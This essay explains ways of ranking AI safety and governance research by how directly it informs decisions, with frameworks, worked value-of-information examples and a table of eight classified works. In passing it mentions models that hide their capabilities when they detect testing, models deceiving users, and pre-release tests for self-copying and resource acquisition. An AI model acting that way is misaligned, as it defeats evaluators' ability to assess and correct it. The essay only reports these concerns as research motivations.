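# Prioritising AI safety research by its closeness to practical action

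## What does it mean for AI safety research to be close to practical action?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm and how to make its arrival go well. The work varies widely. A philosopher may study how much weight future generations deserve, a political scientist may study how rival states come to trust each other, and an engineer may work on a single test that a new model must pass before its release. All of them compete for grants and recruits, so somebody has to compare their work. One way is by closeness to practical action, meaning how much more thinking is needed before anyone can act on the result.

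### The two fields and the people who act on them

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Alignment researchers change how a model learns so that it does what its designers intended, then test whether the change worked. Testing is hard because a model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do. Alignment is one part of technical AI safety research, which also includes measuring what models can do, monitoring them after release and preparing society for failures. Researchers do this work at the companies that build the models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and non-profit organisations. The roughly 100 contributors to the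 Singapore document included staff from all four kinds of organisation.

AI governance research studies the rules and institutions around AI. Dafoe (2022) uses "governance" descriptively for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively for the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. Governance includes company release policies and engineers' habits as well as the work of governments. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, includes technical governance (for example, ways to check that a developer has kept a promise), policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. Lawyers, economists, political scientists and former officials do most of this work in universities, think tanks, government offices and the policy teams of AI developers. Some writers,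 including Casper and Mindermann in defining their scope, use "AI safety research" only for technical work, but including governance is more convenient when deciding how to divide resources between the two.

Developers use AI safety research when they decide how to train a model, whether to release it and with what safeguards. Casper and Mindermann observe that risk assessments now determine whether a company can deploy a system that cost billions of dollars. Governments use the research when they write laws, set standards or negotiate with each other. Funders act earlier, by deciding which research gets done.

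### From values to a negotiation

In a 2019 essay for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on existential risk strategy, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sorted research into levels, running from values through strategy and tactics to implementation. Other authors divide the same range differently. The order is easiest to see by following one example through every level.

Values research, at the top, is roughly ethics, the study of what people should aim for. Someone might conclude that the long-run future matters a great deal because most of the people who will ever live may live then. This leads fairly naturally to the high-level goal of reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other disaster that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Someone who cares mainly about present suffering, including that of animals, might instead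 want to minimise the suffering of farm animals, and the lower levels of this example would be of little use to them.

The next level is strategy research, which Rozendal and colleagues define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". If the goal is to reduce existential risk, strategy researchers study how a community should split its effort between AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and what drives the risk in each case. Suppose they conclude that AI accounts for a large share of the risk, and that developers and states cut corners on safety when they fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. One strategic goal is then to reduce this competitive pressure.

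Tactics research studies how to carry out one part of that plan. The essay's example is how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. The candidate answers at this level are fairly concrete. Scientists from the two countries could meet regularly. The governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. Engineers could design hardware that lets one side show it is keeping a commitment without giving away its secrets. Casper and Mindermann include this last direction among their research priorities.

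Implementation is carrying out the plan, which in this example means holding a particular negotiation. Somebody chooses the date, the agenda and the delegation. The two sides might negotiate how many hours each has to notify the other after an incident. Research continues during implementation, but in a different form. A lawyer compares two wordings of one clause, and a translator checks that "incident" covers the same events in both languages.

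Each level takes the answer from the level above as its input. If the strategist was wrong to think that competitive pressure contributes much to the risk, a well-run negotiation achieves less than its organisers think. But lower levels also inform higher ones. Negotiators may learn that the other side will discuss accidents but not military uses, which the strategist needed to know before drawing up the plan. Rozendal and colleagues presented the order as one-way for clarity, though one of them conceded to a reader that the real process is "very iterative". They also treat the boundary between strategy and tactics as gradual. A study of how to build prudent national AI policies can both inform high-level strategy and answer a tactical question, so not every project has one correct label.

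### Directness, and four things it is not

Directness is how closely a piece of research informs action. A rough way to gauge it is to count the steps that remain between the finding and a particular decision, such as further studies, judgements about what the finding means, a plan, and a recommendation to someone with the authority to follow it.

How close a finding is to practical action depends on the decision in question, so that decision has to be identified first. If a test shows that a new model can help a novice break into computer networks, the result bears immediately on the developer's decision about whether to release it. A legislator would still need to find out whether other companies' models can do the same, whether a law could reach them, and what it should require. The International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of the evidence by independent experts, falls somewhere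 in between. It is meant to inform policymaking but contains no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). A minister who reads it will know more about the risks but will still need someone to work out which measures would help and which of those could pass.

How directly research informs action is different from how important it is, though people easily confuse the two. Rozendal and colleagues note in a footnote that low-level research may well be important and of high quality, since the level only refers to "how closely it informs action". For example, work on whether to seek an agreement and work on a single clause of it can both matter a great deal, since an error in one clause can undo years of diplomacy.

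Closeness to practical action is also separate from quality. A careless memo on how a named official should vote tomorrow is about as close to action as research gets. An excellent argument in population ethics (the part of philosophy concerned with how to value the existence of different numbers of people) may still give its reader nothing to act on immediately.

Breadth is harder to separate from directness, because less direct questions tend to have more widely relevant answers and less specific recommendations. But the correlation is weak. How much computation a human brain performs is a narrow question, but an indirect one. Strategists have taken an interest in it because the answer might help them estimate when human-level AI will arrive, and that estimate would affect what people do only by informing which plans are worth starting. Whether a government should require every AI developer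 to report serious incidents is a broad question, but it is direct because a legislature can vote on it.

A more direct project, with fewer steps between it and its effect, won't necessarily have that effect sooner. Building a coalition behind a policy is practical work near the end of the chain, but it can take decades. An abstract argument can have an effect within weeks if it reaches and convinces a funder who is about to choose between two programmes.

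### Two meanings of "low-level" and "basic"

"Low-level" and "basic" have similar meanings in ordinary English but opposite ones in discussions of research priorities. In the Convergence essay, low-level research is close to practical action, while values research is at the top. In science policy, "basic" or "foundational" research usually means work that people pursue for the sake of understanding, without a particular application in view, so it is usually far from action.

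In computing and neuroscience, "low-level" has a further meaning. It refers to fine detail, such as machine instructions as opposed to a program's purpose, or single cells as opposed to behaviour. In that sense, a researcher who examines individual neurons in a language model (the small computing units that make up the network) is doing very low-level work, but that work is usually far from a decision. Suppose she discovers which inputs activate one neuron. Before a developer could use the discovery, somebody would have to show that the neuron contributes to a worrying behaviour, such as deceiving users. Others would have to check that the same holds in newer models, build a monitor based on the finding and test whether it catches real cases. The company would then have to trust the monitor enough to let it affect a release.

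An engineer who tests whether users can get round the safeguards on a model due out on Friday is asking an equally narrow question, but his answer might delay the release. Both people are doing "low-level technical work", but that phrase describes how detailed the work is. How direct it is depends on what decision it informs and what remains to be done before that decision.

### Why the order matters

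None of this yet implies that anyone should prefer one level to another. That depends on marginal value, the good done by adding one more of something, such as a grant or a researcher, to what is already there. A level can be very important and still gain little from another researcher if it already has most of the people it can use.

Much of the good that research does is value of information, the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Suppose a funder must choose between project A, which will certainly do 10 units of good, and project B, which has a one-in-four chance of doing 30 and otherwise does nothing. B averages 7.5, so she picks A and gets 10. If a study could tell her in advance how B will turn out, she would pick B a quarter of the time and A the rest, for an average of 15. The study is therefore worth up to 5 units to her. If B could do at most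 9, the study would be worth nothing to her, however interesting, because no result would change her choice.

Some information changes much more than one grant. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls information a crucial consideration if it "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". In his example, a hiker in a forest carefully works out how much water to carry and which exact heading to take, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier reasoning about direction worthless. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* links the search for such considerations to the general aim of maximising the value of information. These considerations can come from the top of the order, from ethics and grand strategy, and Rozendal and colleagues expect strategy research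 to find more of them. They can also come from small practical details, as when the hiker finds the loose magnet by looking closely at the compass.

The resources to divide among the levels are growing but still small in places. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, an opinion column for Bloomberg, Olson (2026) suggested from a rough estimate of company staffing that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, though only the order of magnitude deserves much weight. Funding is rising quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of grantmakers, reports that the same funder gave $400 million through 226 grants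 in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. (The figures for 2024 and 2025 may not cover the same kinds of grant.) The bulletin lists 70 staff for this work, or roughly $14 million per person in 2026 if the forecast holds. When these staff assess strategy papers, they have less time to assess safety tests.

So people choose among levels even if they don't use the word. A funder that invites both strategic analysis and legal drafting in the same call will have to rank one against the other. A group that never discusses strategy still follows one, and Rozendal and colleagues describe a common unspoken strategy of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. Even a careful list of priorities involves such a choice. Casper and Mindermann hope their list will inform research funding, and they say that it leaves out AI policy research. A government that funded only projects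 from that list would fund no policy research, perhaps without anyone in the government having proposed this.

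## How can alignment and governance research be sorted by how directly it informs decisions?

The levels in the Convergence essay had a longer predecessor, and another author later adapted them to AI governance. All three schemes came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They follow roughly the same order, from questions about what matters down to practical steps, but the dividing lines fall in different places.

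### A chain of decisions

*The Values-to-Actions Decision Chain* (Remmelt, 2018) splits the problem of doing good into a series of decisions, from the most abstract to the most concrete. Its example is an ethics professor who begins with a view about the nature of morality and settles on hedonistic utilitarianism, roughly the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. He concludes that people in developing countries should not suffer unnecessarily, so he chooses global poverty as his focus, easily treatable diseases as the problem, and a campaign for people in rich countries to pledge 1% of their income as the intervention. The more concrete levels are a non-profit, a team, a TED talk, one comparison within the talk, and finally the vibration of his vocal cords as he makes it.

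Remmelt lists twelve steps and admits that the divisions between them are somewhat arbitrary. He orders them by construal level, a term from psychology for how abstractly someone views a problem. Research on moral uncertainty requires very abstract thinking, while making a newcomer feel welcome at a meeting requires attention to detail.

No single person does all the work in the chain. The professor needs an executive director, who needs a web developer to build the page where a donor pays for bed nets, and someone still has to hand out the nets. If the donor ignores the campaign's reasoning and gives to a local charity instead, the professor's work in ethics achieves nothing. The handovers are the most useful part of the chain for sorting research because they draw attention to who will use a result next.

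Remmelt also thought that people in the movement tended to focus on either prioritising causes or getting things done, and neglected the decisions in between about which problem, intervention and project to choose. This was one community organiser's impression in 2018. He did not base it on psychological studies, and said this seemed to be the weakest part of his post.

One reader asked what the model added to the usual talk of "levels of meta". In a 2022 note, Remmelt called his early writing on decision-making "useful but cocky". He thought it explained how people use values to divide up the states of the world they must decide between, but not how a choice arises from more deeply embedded values. This is a bigger problem for a theory of how people choose than for a way of sorting research, because a funder can use the order without believing that anybody reasons all the way down from meta-ethics.

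### Three levels and two kinds of supporting research

Rozendal and colleagues drew on the same kind of goal hierarchy but reduced it to three levels of research (values, strategy and tactics), followed by implementation. They added two classes of research alongside these levels. Informing research is about what the world is like, such as how quickly computing power is getting cheaper. Improvement research provides better methods and concepts for other research. Their example is work on what role intuitions should play in moral philosophy, which would improve values research.

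Rozendal and colleagues argue that someone who learns of a better method for writing genes can't tell how the news should affect what she does without any strategic understanding. If she already has a model of where biological risks come from, she can work out which parts of it the news changes.

Definitions differ on whether informing research belongs to the level it informs. On a narrow definition, strategy research is only the construction of strategies. Rozendal and colleagues prefer a broad definition, which also covers factual and methodological work on issues that matter for strategy. Suppose a funder makes ten equal grants, of which two compare overall plans, five forecast technical progress for strategists, and three produce draft rules. She spends 20% of her money on strategy research by the narrow definition and 70% by the broad one. So two people who disagree about whether strategy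 research is neglected may only be using the term differently.

In a follow-up, Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four components. Researchers map the available actions and their possible consequences, combine actions into strategies, model the effects of each strategy, and then prioritise among them. For instance, a funder could pay for PhDs in biosecurity, recruit senior researchers to the field, or put biosecurity experts in touch with policymakers. These actions may achieve more together than separately, and their order may matter.

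Tactics research has roughly the same components but addresses more concrete questions, such as whether to approach potential AI safety researchers by email or in person. It is therefore not possible to tell a project's level from its method, since two researchers may both build causal models and rank options, and differ only in the scale of those options.

### A spectrum for AI governance

In 2022 Sam Clarke narrowed the scheme to AI governance and extended it at the practical end. *A summary of current work in AI governance* describes his version as a spectrum that runs from strategy research, which sets the priorities, through tactics research, policy development and advocacy to implementation. The spectrum omits values research because Clarke was describing the work of people who already shared a concern for the very long-term effects of AI. Field-building, meaning work to bring people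 into the field and make it more effective, doesn't clearly fit on the spectrum.

An example shows the added stages. Suppose strategists conclude AI could make nuclear war more likely, and tactics researchers propose that governments commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. A policy developer then has to decide exactly what to ask for, including whether the commitment covers software that only filters warning signals. An advocate works out who should put the request to which minister, and when. If the minister agrees, civil servants and military officers have to change how they buy and run equipment. A gap in the wording could make the commitment useless even if the strategy and tactics were right, which is one reason to treat policy development as a separate skill.

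Clarke also distinguished targeted strategy research, which people do to help answer a question they have already identified, from exploratory strategy research. Estimating the brain's computing power in order to forecast advanced AI is targeted. Studying China's industrial policy is exploratory if the researcher expects it to help with several strategic questions but can't yet name them. Exploratory work is some way from informing a decision, but no particular decision has been identified, so its directness can't be gauged by counting the steps to one.

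He treated a question's scope as a separate matter. "How much existential risk does advanced AI pose?" is broader than "How much of that risk comes from AI agents that seek influence?", but both are strategy questions. Narrow questions are often easier to make progress on, so a junior strategist may do well to choose one.

*A summary of current work in AI governance* uses a different arrangement, based partly on who makes the decisions. Besides strategy and field-building, it has one category for work aimed at industry and another for work aimed at governments. It puts tests of AI models under industry because companies were making nearly all the important decisions about training and release, though it notes that the results could also inform future regulation. It puts technical standards under industry too, but says they could have gone under government. This arrangement works well with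 Clarke's spectrum because together they show roughly how far a project is from a decision and who makes that decision.

### Older ways of sorting science

Government statisticians have sorted research into three types for over half a century. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps this division in its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). Basic research is done for the sake of understanding. Applied research seeks new knowledge mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make or improve products and processes.

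The OECD gives some examples from economics. An economist who studies whether a market economy has a natural equilibrium is doing basic research. One who studies a type of auction that might suit the sale of radio frequencies is doing applied research. A national telecommunications authority that develops its own method for auctioning those frequencies is doing experimental development.

The OECD recommends telling the types apart by considering how soon the results are likely to be applicable and how many fields they could apply to. Both criteria are only loosely related to directness. The "basic" category also combines work that Rozendal and colleagues would keep apart. An argument about the moral value of future people and a study of single neurons in a language model could both be basic research, but only the argument belongs at the top of their order. The OECD does have a subcategory,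 "oriented basic research", for work that people expect to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised problems. Much research on the inner workings of AI models would fit there.

At the practical end, the OECD's distinction between routine testing and research is useful. Routine tests are not research, even when researchers run them. For example, blood tests at a check-up are ordinary medical care, while a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is research. AI developers tend to call both kinds of work "evals", but by the same reasoning, running an established set of safety tests on each new AI model is implementation, and devising a test for a danger that nobody could previously measure is research.

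In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes replaced the line between basic and applied research with two axes: whether researchers seek fundamental understanding, and whether they have a use in mind. As Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* explains, the physicist Niels Bohr represents the search for understanding alone and the inventor Thomas Edison the search for a use alone. Louis Pasteur, who pursued both, represents what Stokes called "use-inspired basic research". The essay *Pasteur's Quadrant*, named after the book, describes basic and applied research as orthogonal rather than opposed, so research can become more applied without becoming less basic. Someone who wants to build a deception detector, and studies why models deceive people in order to do so, would be in Pasteur's quadrant but perhaps several years from a working detector.

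Stokes left the fourth quadrant unnamed. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a conference abstract, proposes naming it after Enrico Fermi. The quadrant would cover work that uses existing knowledge to create a new capability, as when nuclear physics led to the atom bomb. Building a monitor for AI models from published findings would be a smaller example.

Issues in Science and Technology objects that these categories depend on researchers' motives at the time, and so ignore how others later used their work. Motives are also hard to separate. The inventors of the transistor won the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for discovering the transistor effect, but they had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate it.

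Sources disagree about what Stokes recommended. Issues in Science and Technology presents him as arguing that research is best done in Pasteur's quadrant. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* says he never ranked that quadrant above the others or suggested that governments should favour it, and that he aimed to refute the idea that knowledge flows only from basic to applied research. The second account is more convincing because it goes through what Stokes did and didn't claim. If it is right, a funder who wants to favour use-inspired work needs a different argument.

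In a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, the sociologist Carol Weiss described seven models of how policymakers use social science. In her problem-solving model, officials face a defined decision and a study supplies information they lack. In her enlightenment model, ideas and general findings gradually spread among informed people and change how they think about an issue, without anyone tracing a decision to a particular study. Weiss believed that most social research has its influence in this second way. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

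Directness suits the problem-solving model, where the steps between a study and a decision are fairly clear. It is less informative about enlightenment, since a concept can reach a minister through a newspaper column without passing through tactics or policy development at all. False generalisations can spread in the same way, as Weiss recognised. (Her "tactical model" has nothing to do with tactics research. It covers cases such as an agency that uses research to deflect criticism.)

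### Eight pieces of work

The schemes are harder to apply to real work than to describe. The first of the table's eight examples, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is a moral philosophy paper about what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) attempts the estimate that Clarke gives as an example of targeted research. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) measures how a language model's prediction errors fall as its size, training data and computing power increase.

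Two of the examples are policy proposals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) collects ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any extremely large profits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, commented on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021.

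The remaining two are technical. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) is a study in interpretability, which examines what happens inside AI models. It identified millions of features, or patterns of internal activity, in a model from the AI company Anthropic, many of them corresponding to recognisable concepts.

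| Work | Placing | Reason | A defensible rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste* | Values | The argument depends on how much potential future lives matter | Strategy, because Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should come before faster technological progress |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | Informing research for strategy | Forecasters can use it to estimate when human-level AI will arrive | Strategy itself, on the broad definition |
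| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Informing research for strategy | It helps forecasters predict what larger models will be able to do | Informing research for implementation, at a company that is deciding how to divide its computing budget between model size and data |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Tactics | It offers ways to serve a goal already chosen, which is to reduce the pressure to cut corners | Strategy, because it maps a wide range of options |
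| *The Windfall Clause* | Tactics | It is one tool for weakening the incentive to race and for reducing inequality | Policy development, because O'Keefe and colleagues considered the terms of a legal commitment |
| Comments on the draft AI Act | Policy development | The institute proposed changes to a particular text | Advocacy, because the institute wanted lawmakers to adopt them |
| Test of GPT-4 | Implementation | The testers examined a particular model shortly before its release | Improvement research, because testers elsewhere could reuse a new method |
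| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Informing research, with no agreed level | It describes how one model represents concepts | Tactics, for someone who plans to detect deception from inside a model |

Every row could plausibly be assigned a different level. For the policy work, the alternative is usually the neighbouring level, so the choice matters little. The windfall clause's level doesn't depend on whether any company ever signed one. The technical work can shift further, depending on who is making the decision. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements are several steps from a decision for someone thinking about national strategy, but only a step or two for an engineer planning the next training run. Eight examples can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a label for technical work means little unless it specifies the decision-maker.

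### Where the sorting fails

Convergence Analysis explains that the line between strategy and tactics is gradual because every intervention consists of still more concrete steps. The OECD faces a similar difficulty in classifying the search for a treatment during an epidemic, which may involve both basic and applied research. It recommends classifying each project separately and dividing some projects further. The same approach would help with a grant to invent a safety test and run it on five models, because inventing the test and running it belong in different categories.

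A ladder of levels can also obscure how practical work informs more theoretical work. The OECD warns that the order of its three types is not a sequence, and Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of James Watt, who invented his steam engine before anyone had formulated the laws of thermodynamics. Remmelt worried about what he called "ideological rust", in which people who make high-level decisions stop receiving or responding to information from below, and their models drift away from reality. In 2018 he noted that much alignment research rested on ideas such as the intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI), and he doubted whether leaders in the field were taking in news about machine learning quickly enough. He proposed running many small local experiments and passing the results to the people at the top, reasoning that a team of 24 can't gather as much detail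 as a thousand committed people exchanging what they learn.

Technical alignment has no agreed place in any of these schemes. Clarke's spectrum covers only governance. Rozendal and colleagues tentatively equate AI policy with tactics research on AI risk, and AI governance with AI strategy and AI policy together, but they offer no equivalent for alignment. Giving alignment work a single label would hide the different roles it can play. For example, a new training method that makes models more honest could count as tactics research if the strategy is to build trustworthy models, or as improvement research if other scientists mainly use it to get better answers from models in their experiments. Once a company trains a product with it, the work is implementation.

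### What the sorting is good for

The levels are most useful for finding the assumptions that a project takes from the levels above it. The case that *The Windfall Clause* would reduce racing depends on the strategic claim that companies would compete less fiercely if they had already agreed to share any windfall profits. A reviewer who notices this can assess the claim separately from the legal work, since either may be sound while the other is doubtful.

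The levels also help people see who has to act next. If a funder has paid for six papers on why governments should monitor AI development and nobody is turning them into a proposal that a ministry could adopt, a seventh paper will probably change little. Remmelt advised people to specialise at the level they are good at and to exchange work with people at other levels, which requires knowing who works at those levels.

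Finally, the more directly research informs a decision, the more it should be judged on timeliness. Even a careful safety test loses much of its value if it arrives a week after the release it was for, whereas a philosophical argument loses almost nothing from a week's delay, and its readers should care far more about whether it is right.

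## Why might values and strategy deserve attention first?

Rozendal and colleagues sorted research into levels partly to recommend that people who work on existential risk put more effort into strategy. They assumed that these people already roughly agree about values. Several arguments support the recommendation, and some are much stronger than others.

### Assumptions that nobody has examined

Technical work can depend on strategic assumptions just as *The Windfall Clause* does. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably assumes that reliable models make the world safer. But reliable models are also more profitable, so the engineer's work may attract investment that speeds up AI development. Convergence Analysis later collected "crucial questions" about the long-term future, including how likely safety work is to accelerate AI and whether that would increase the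 overall risk. The engineer can't answer these questions with their own experiments.

Rozendal and colleagues think unstated models of this kind are often wrong in young fields, because people have given them little thought and had no feedback on them. One of the three authors pointed out to a reader that companies at least learn from their profits whether a strategy is working, while organisations trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have no such signal.

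This is a good reason for somebody to examine the assumptions, but it doesn't settle how many people should, since one careful analysis can serve a hundred engineers. Some projects also make sense under almost any strategy. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn thought three recommendations to governments were robust: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn, who was then managing the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tentatively added joint research projects between governments, based in relatively neutral countries. But Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, warned that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. He thought arms races were probably bad but that nobody yet knew the best way to avoid one. People can therefore agree on an aim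 and still need strategy research to choose the means.

### When the sign of an action is unknown

Someone who misjudges the size of an effect wastes some effort, but someone who misjudges its sign, meaning whether it helps or harms, does more damage the more competently she works. Bostrom argues that strategic analysis is especially valuable when the sign is uncertain, writing in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted by Rozendal and colleagues: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

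In his 2014 talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom illustrates the problem by asking whether governments should fund nanotechnology. Apparently they should, because it could improve medicine and provide clean energy. But it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps they shouldn't. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible people will develop it, which favours funding again. But if the responsible developers are already ahead, extra money only brings the danger closer. On the other hand, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, which leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom goes on to consider that superintelligent AI could remove the risks of nanotechnology if it came first, and that opponents of funding would probably alienate scientists whose cooperation they need. He calls such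 a sequence a deliberation ladder, and sees no clear reason to think it ends where he stopped.

The same doubts apply to ordinary actions. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is to bring advanced AI slightly closer, she may have made the world worse in expectation. His best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because cheap computing power would leave less time to prepare and let people build AI with less understanding of it. He found it very difficult to determine whether economic growth was good or bad on balance.

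Flynn reported hearing minimally plausible arguments that, for AI, openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He stressed that people offered these arguments tentatively, to explore the possibilities. Still, he concluded that most concrete policy proposals should wait until the strategic picture was clearer, because a law is hard to reverse and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

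Deliberation ladders also count against strategy research to some extent. If each new consideration reverses the previous conclusion, another year of analysis may only add one more reversal. Bostrom advises people to revise their estimates by less than a new argument seems to warrant, because further arguments will probably follow. Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms makes strategy research valuable only if the research can reduce that uncertainty.

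### What a study is worth

Suppose a government is considering a licensing law for AI developers. The law is worth +100 units with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Passing it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. With perfect information, the government would pass the law only if it were good, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40 units.

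Real studies make mistakes, so suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether the law is good or harmful. The chance that the law is good and the study supports it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that the law is harmful and the study supports it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A government that follows the study gets 48 − 8 = 40 on average, so the study is worth 20.

Now suppose the government starts out 95% confident that the law is good, which makes passing it immediately worth 90. Even after an unfavourable verdict, the law is more likely to be good (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19) than harmful (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). The government would pass it whatever the verdict, so the same study is worth nothing.

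| Initial chance that the law is good | Value of acting now | Value with the study | Gain from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

If *p* is the initial chance that the law is good and *q* is the study's accuracy, the gain with these payoffs is 100 × (*q* − *p*) for any *p* between 0.5 and *q*, and zero for any higher *p*. The study therefore helps only if it is more reliable than the government's existing judgement. The gain is greatest at *p* = 0.5, which supports the claim that strategy research is most useful when people are most uncertain. But when thoughtful people are evenly divided on a question, often no study can answer it reliably. A study with an accuracy of 60% would produce no gain in the original example.

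The figures also depend on the study being free, the government acting on it, and the wait doing no harm. If the delay halved the law's effects, good and bad, the expected value with the study would fall from 40 to 20, no better than acting at once.

### Whether general advice is safer

Rozendal and colleagues also argue that strategy research is less likely than tactics or implementation to cause harm directly. Its recommendations are less likely to be wrong because they are general and imprecise, and other people have more chances to correct them because they are further from action. For example, a paper that recommends more cooperation between the US and China has to get past several sets of critics before it affects a negotiation, while an adviser who offends a minister may close off a whole line of work immediately.

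*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide from 2021, gives similar advice to individuals. It recommends spending the first few years doing research, learning how government works and meeting people in the field instead of pushing a specific proposal, because it is easy to make things worse by accident.

The argument is sound for direct harm. However, a strategic mistake can spread further than a tactical one, since everyone who accepts the strategy makes it too. Later critics will correct it only if they re-examine the strategy, which people who specialise in tactics may have little reason to do. General advice is also less likely to be wrong partly because its author claims less.

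Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that strategy research can do harm in other ways. Someone who maps possible catastrophes may inspire a malicious reader to bring one about. Poor work can confuse important people and make good work harder to find. Strategists who exaggerate the uncertainty could persuade careful people to hold back while careless people take the lead. A commenter on Flynn's post raised a related worry in 2017, that if AI strategists declined to recommend policies, others would do so and gain the influence that comes from being early.

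The original essay overstated the danger of learning from practice. It argued that interacting with governments and other complex systems yields useful information but risks irreversible damage. A reader replied that someone could study past cases, interview officials or work in government without pushing any recommendation. One author agreed, and said they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". With that correction, the argument is only a reason to avoid large interventions before anyone understands their effects, and people can do a lot of practical research without such interventions.

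### The S-curve model

These arguments don't show how the balance between levels should change as a field develops. Rozendal and colleagues proposed a model for this in which the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The marginal value of another researcher is the slope of the curve.

Early work on strategy makes slow progress for two reasons. First, people who are unsure what they value will often study strategic questions that turn out not to matter to them, and the remedy is more work on values. Second, the strategic questions are tangled and vague. Moral philosophy won't clarify them, so strategists have to do that work themselves.

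Flynn called this untangling "disentanglement research", meaning research in areas where even the core concepts, questions and methods are poorly defined. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, gave him the example of working out the range of plausible AI development scenarios and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly from roughly present abilities to superhuman ones. Once someone has set out the possibilities clearly, others can ask which policies would help in each. Flynn thought that very few people were good at this work and that they could be identified only by their past success. He had tried it himself and failed. He compared people waiting to work on policy to the framers of a house, who can't start until the foundation is finished.

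Some readers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central. He thought they disagreed with him mainly about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much the answers would help.

In the middle phase, answers from higher levels have narrowed the range of relevant questions, so more projects produce something useful. Each success raises several new questions, and Rozendal and colleagues expect value to grow exponentially for a while. Growth then slows because researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information that nobody has yet, or belong to a lower level. By then, research at the lower level is past its own slow start, and another researcher would do more good there.

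Suppose, using invented numbers, that another researcher would now add 1 unit of value in ethics, 8 in strategy and 3 in tactics. The next recruit should go into strategy. If the figures ten years later are 1 in ethics, 2 in strategy and 9 in tactics, the next recruit should go into tactics, even though strategy has contributed more in total.

According to the essay, strategy research makes the most sense when a community knows roughly what it wants, is unlikely to change that goal much on further reflection, and doesn't yet know how to achieve it. The essay condenses the model into a rule, "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". This is slightly ambiguous, because the highest level may not be the most sensitive one. The most natural reading is to start with values and move down to the first level where new findings would substantially change people's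 conclusions. In 2019 the authors believed that for existential risk this level was strategy.

The rule is about marginal effort, so it doesn't mean everyone should change what they work on. Moral philosophers may do the most good by staying in moral philosophy. Some tactical findings will be useful under many strategies, and trying out tactics can resolve strategic doubts. A field that already has tactical researchers can also respond faster when the strategy becomes clearer.

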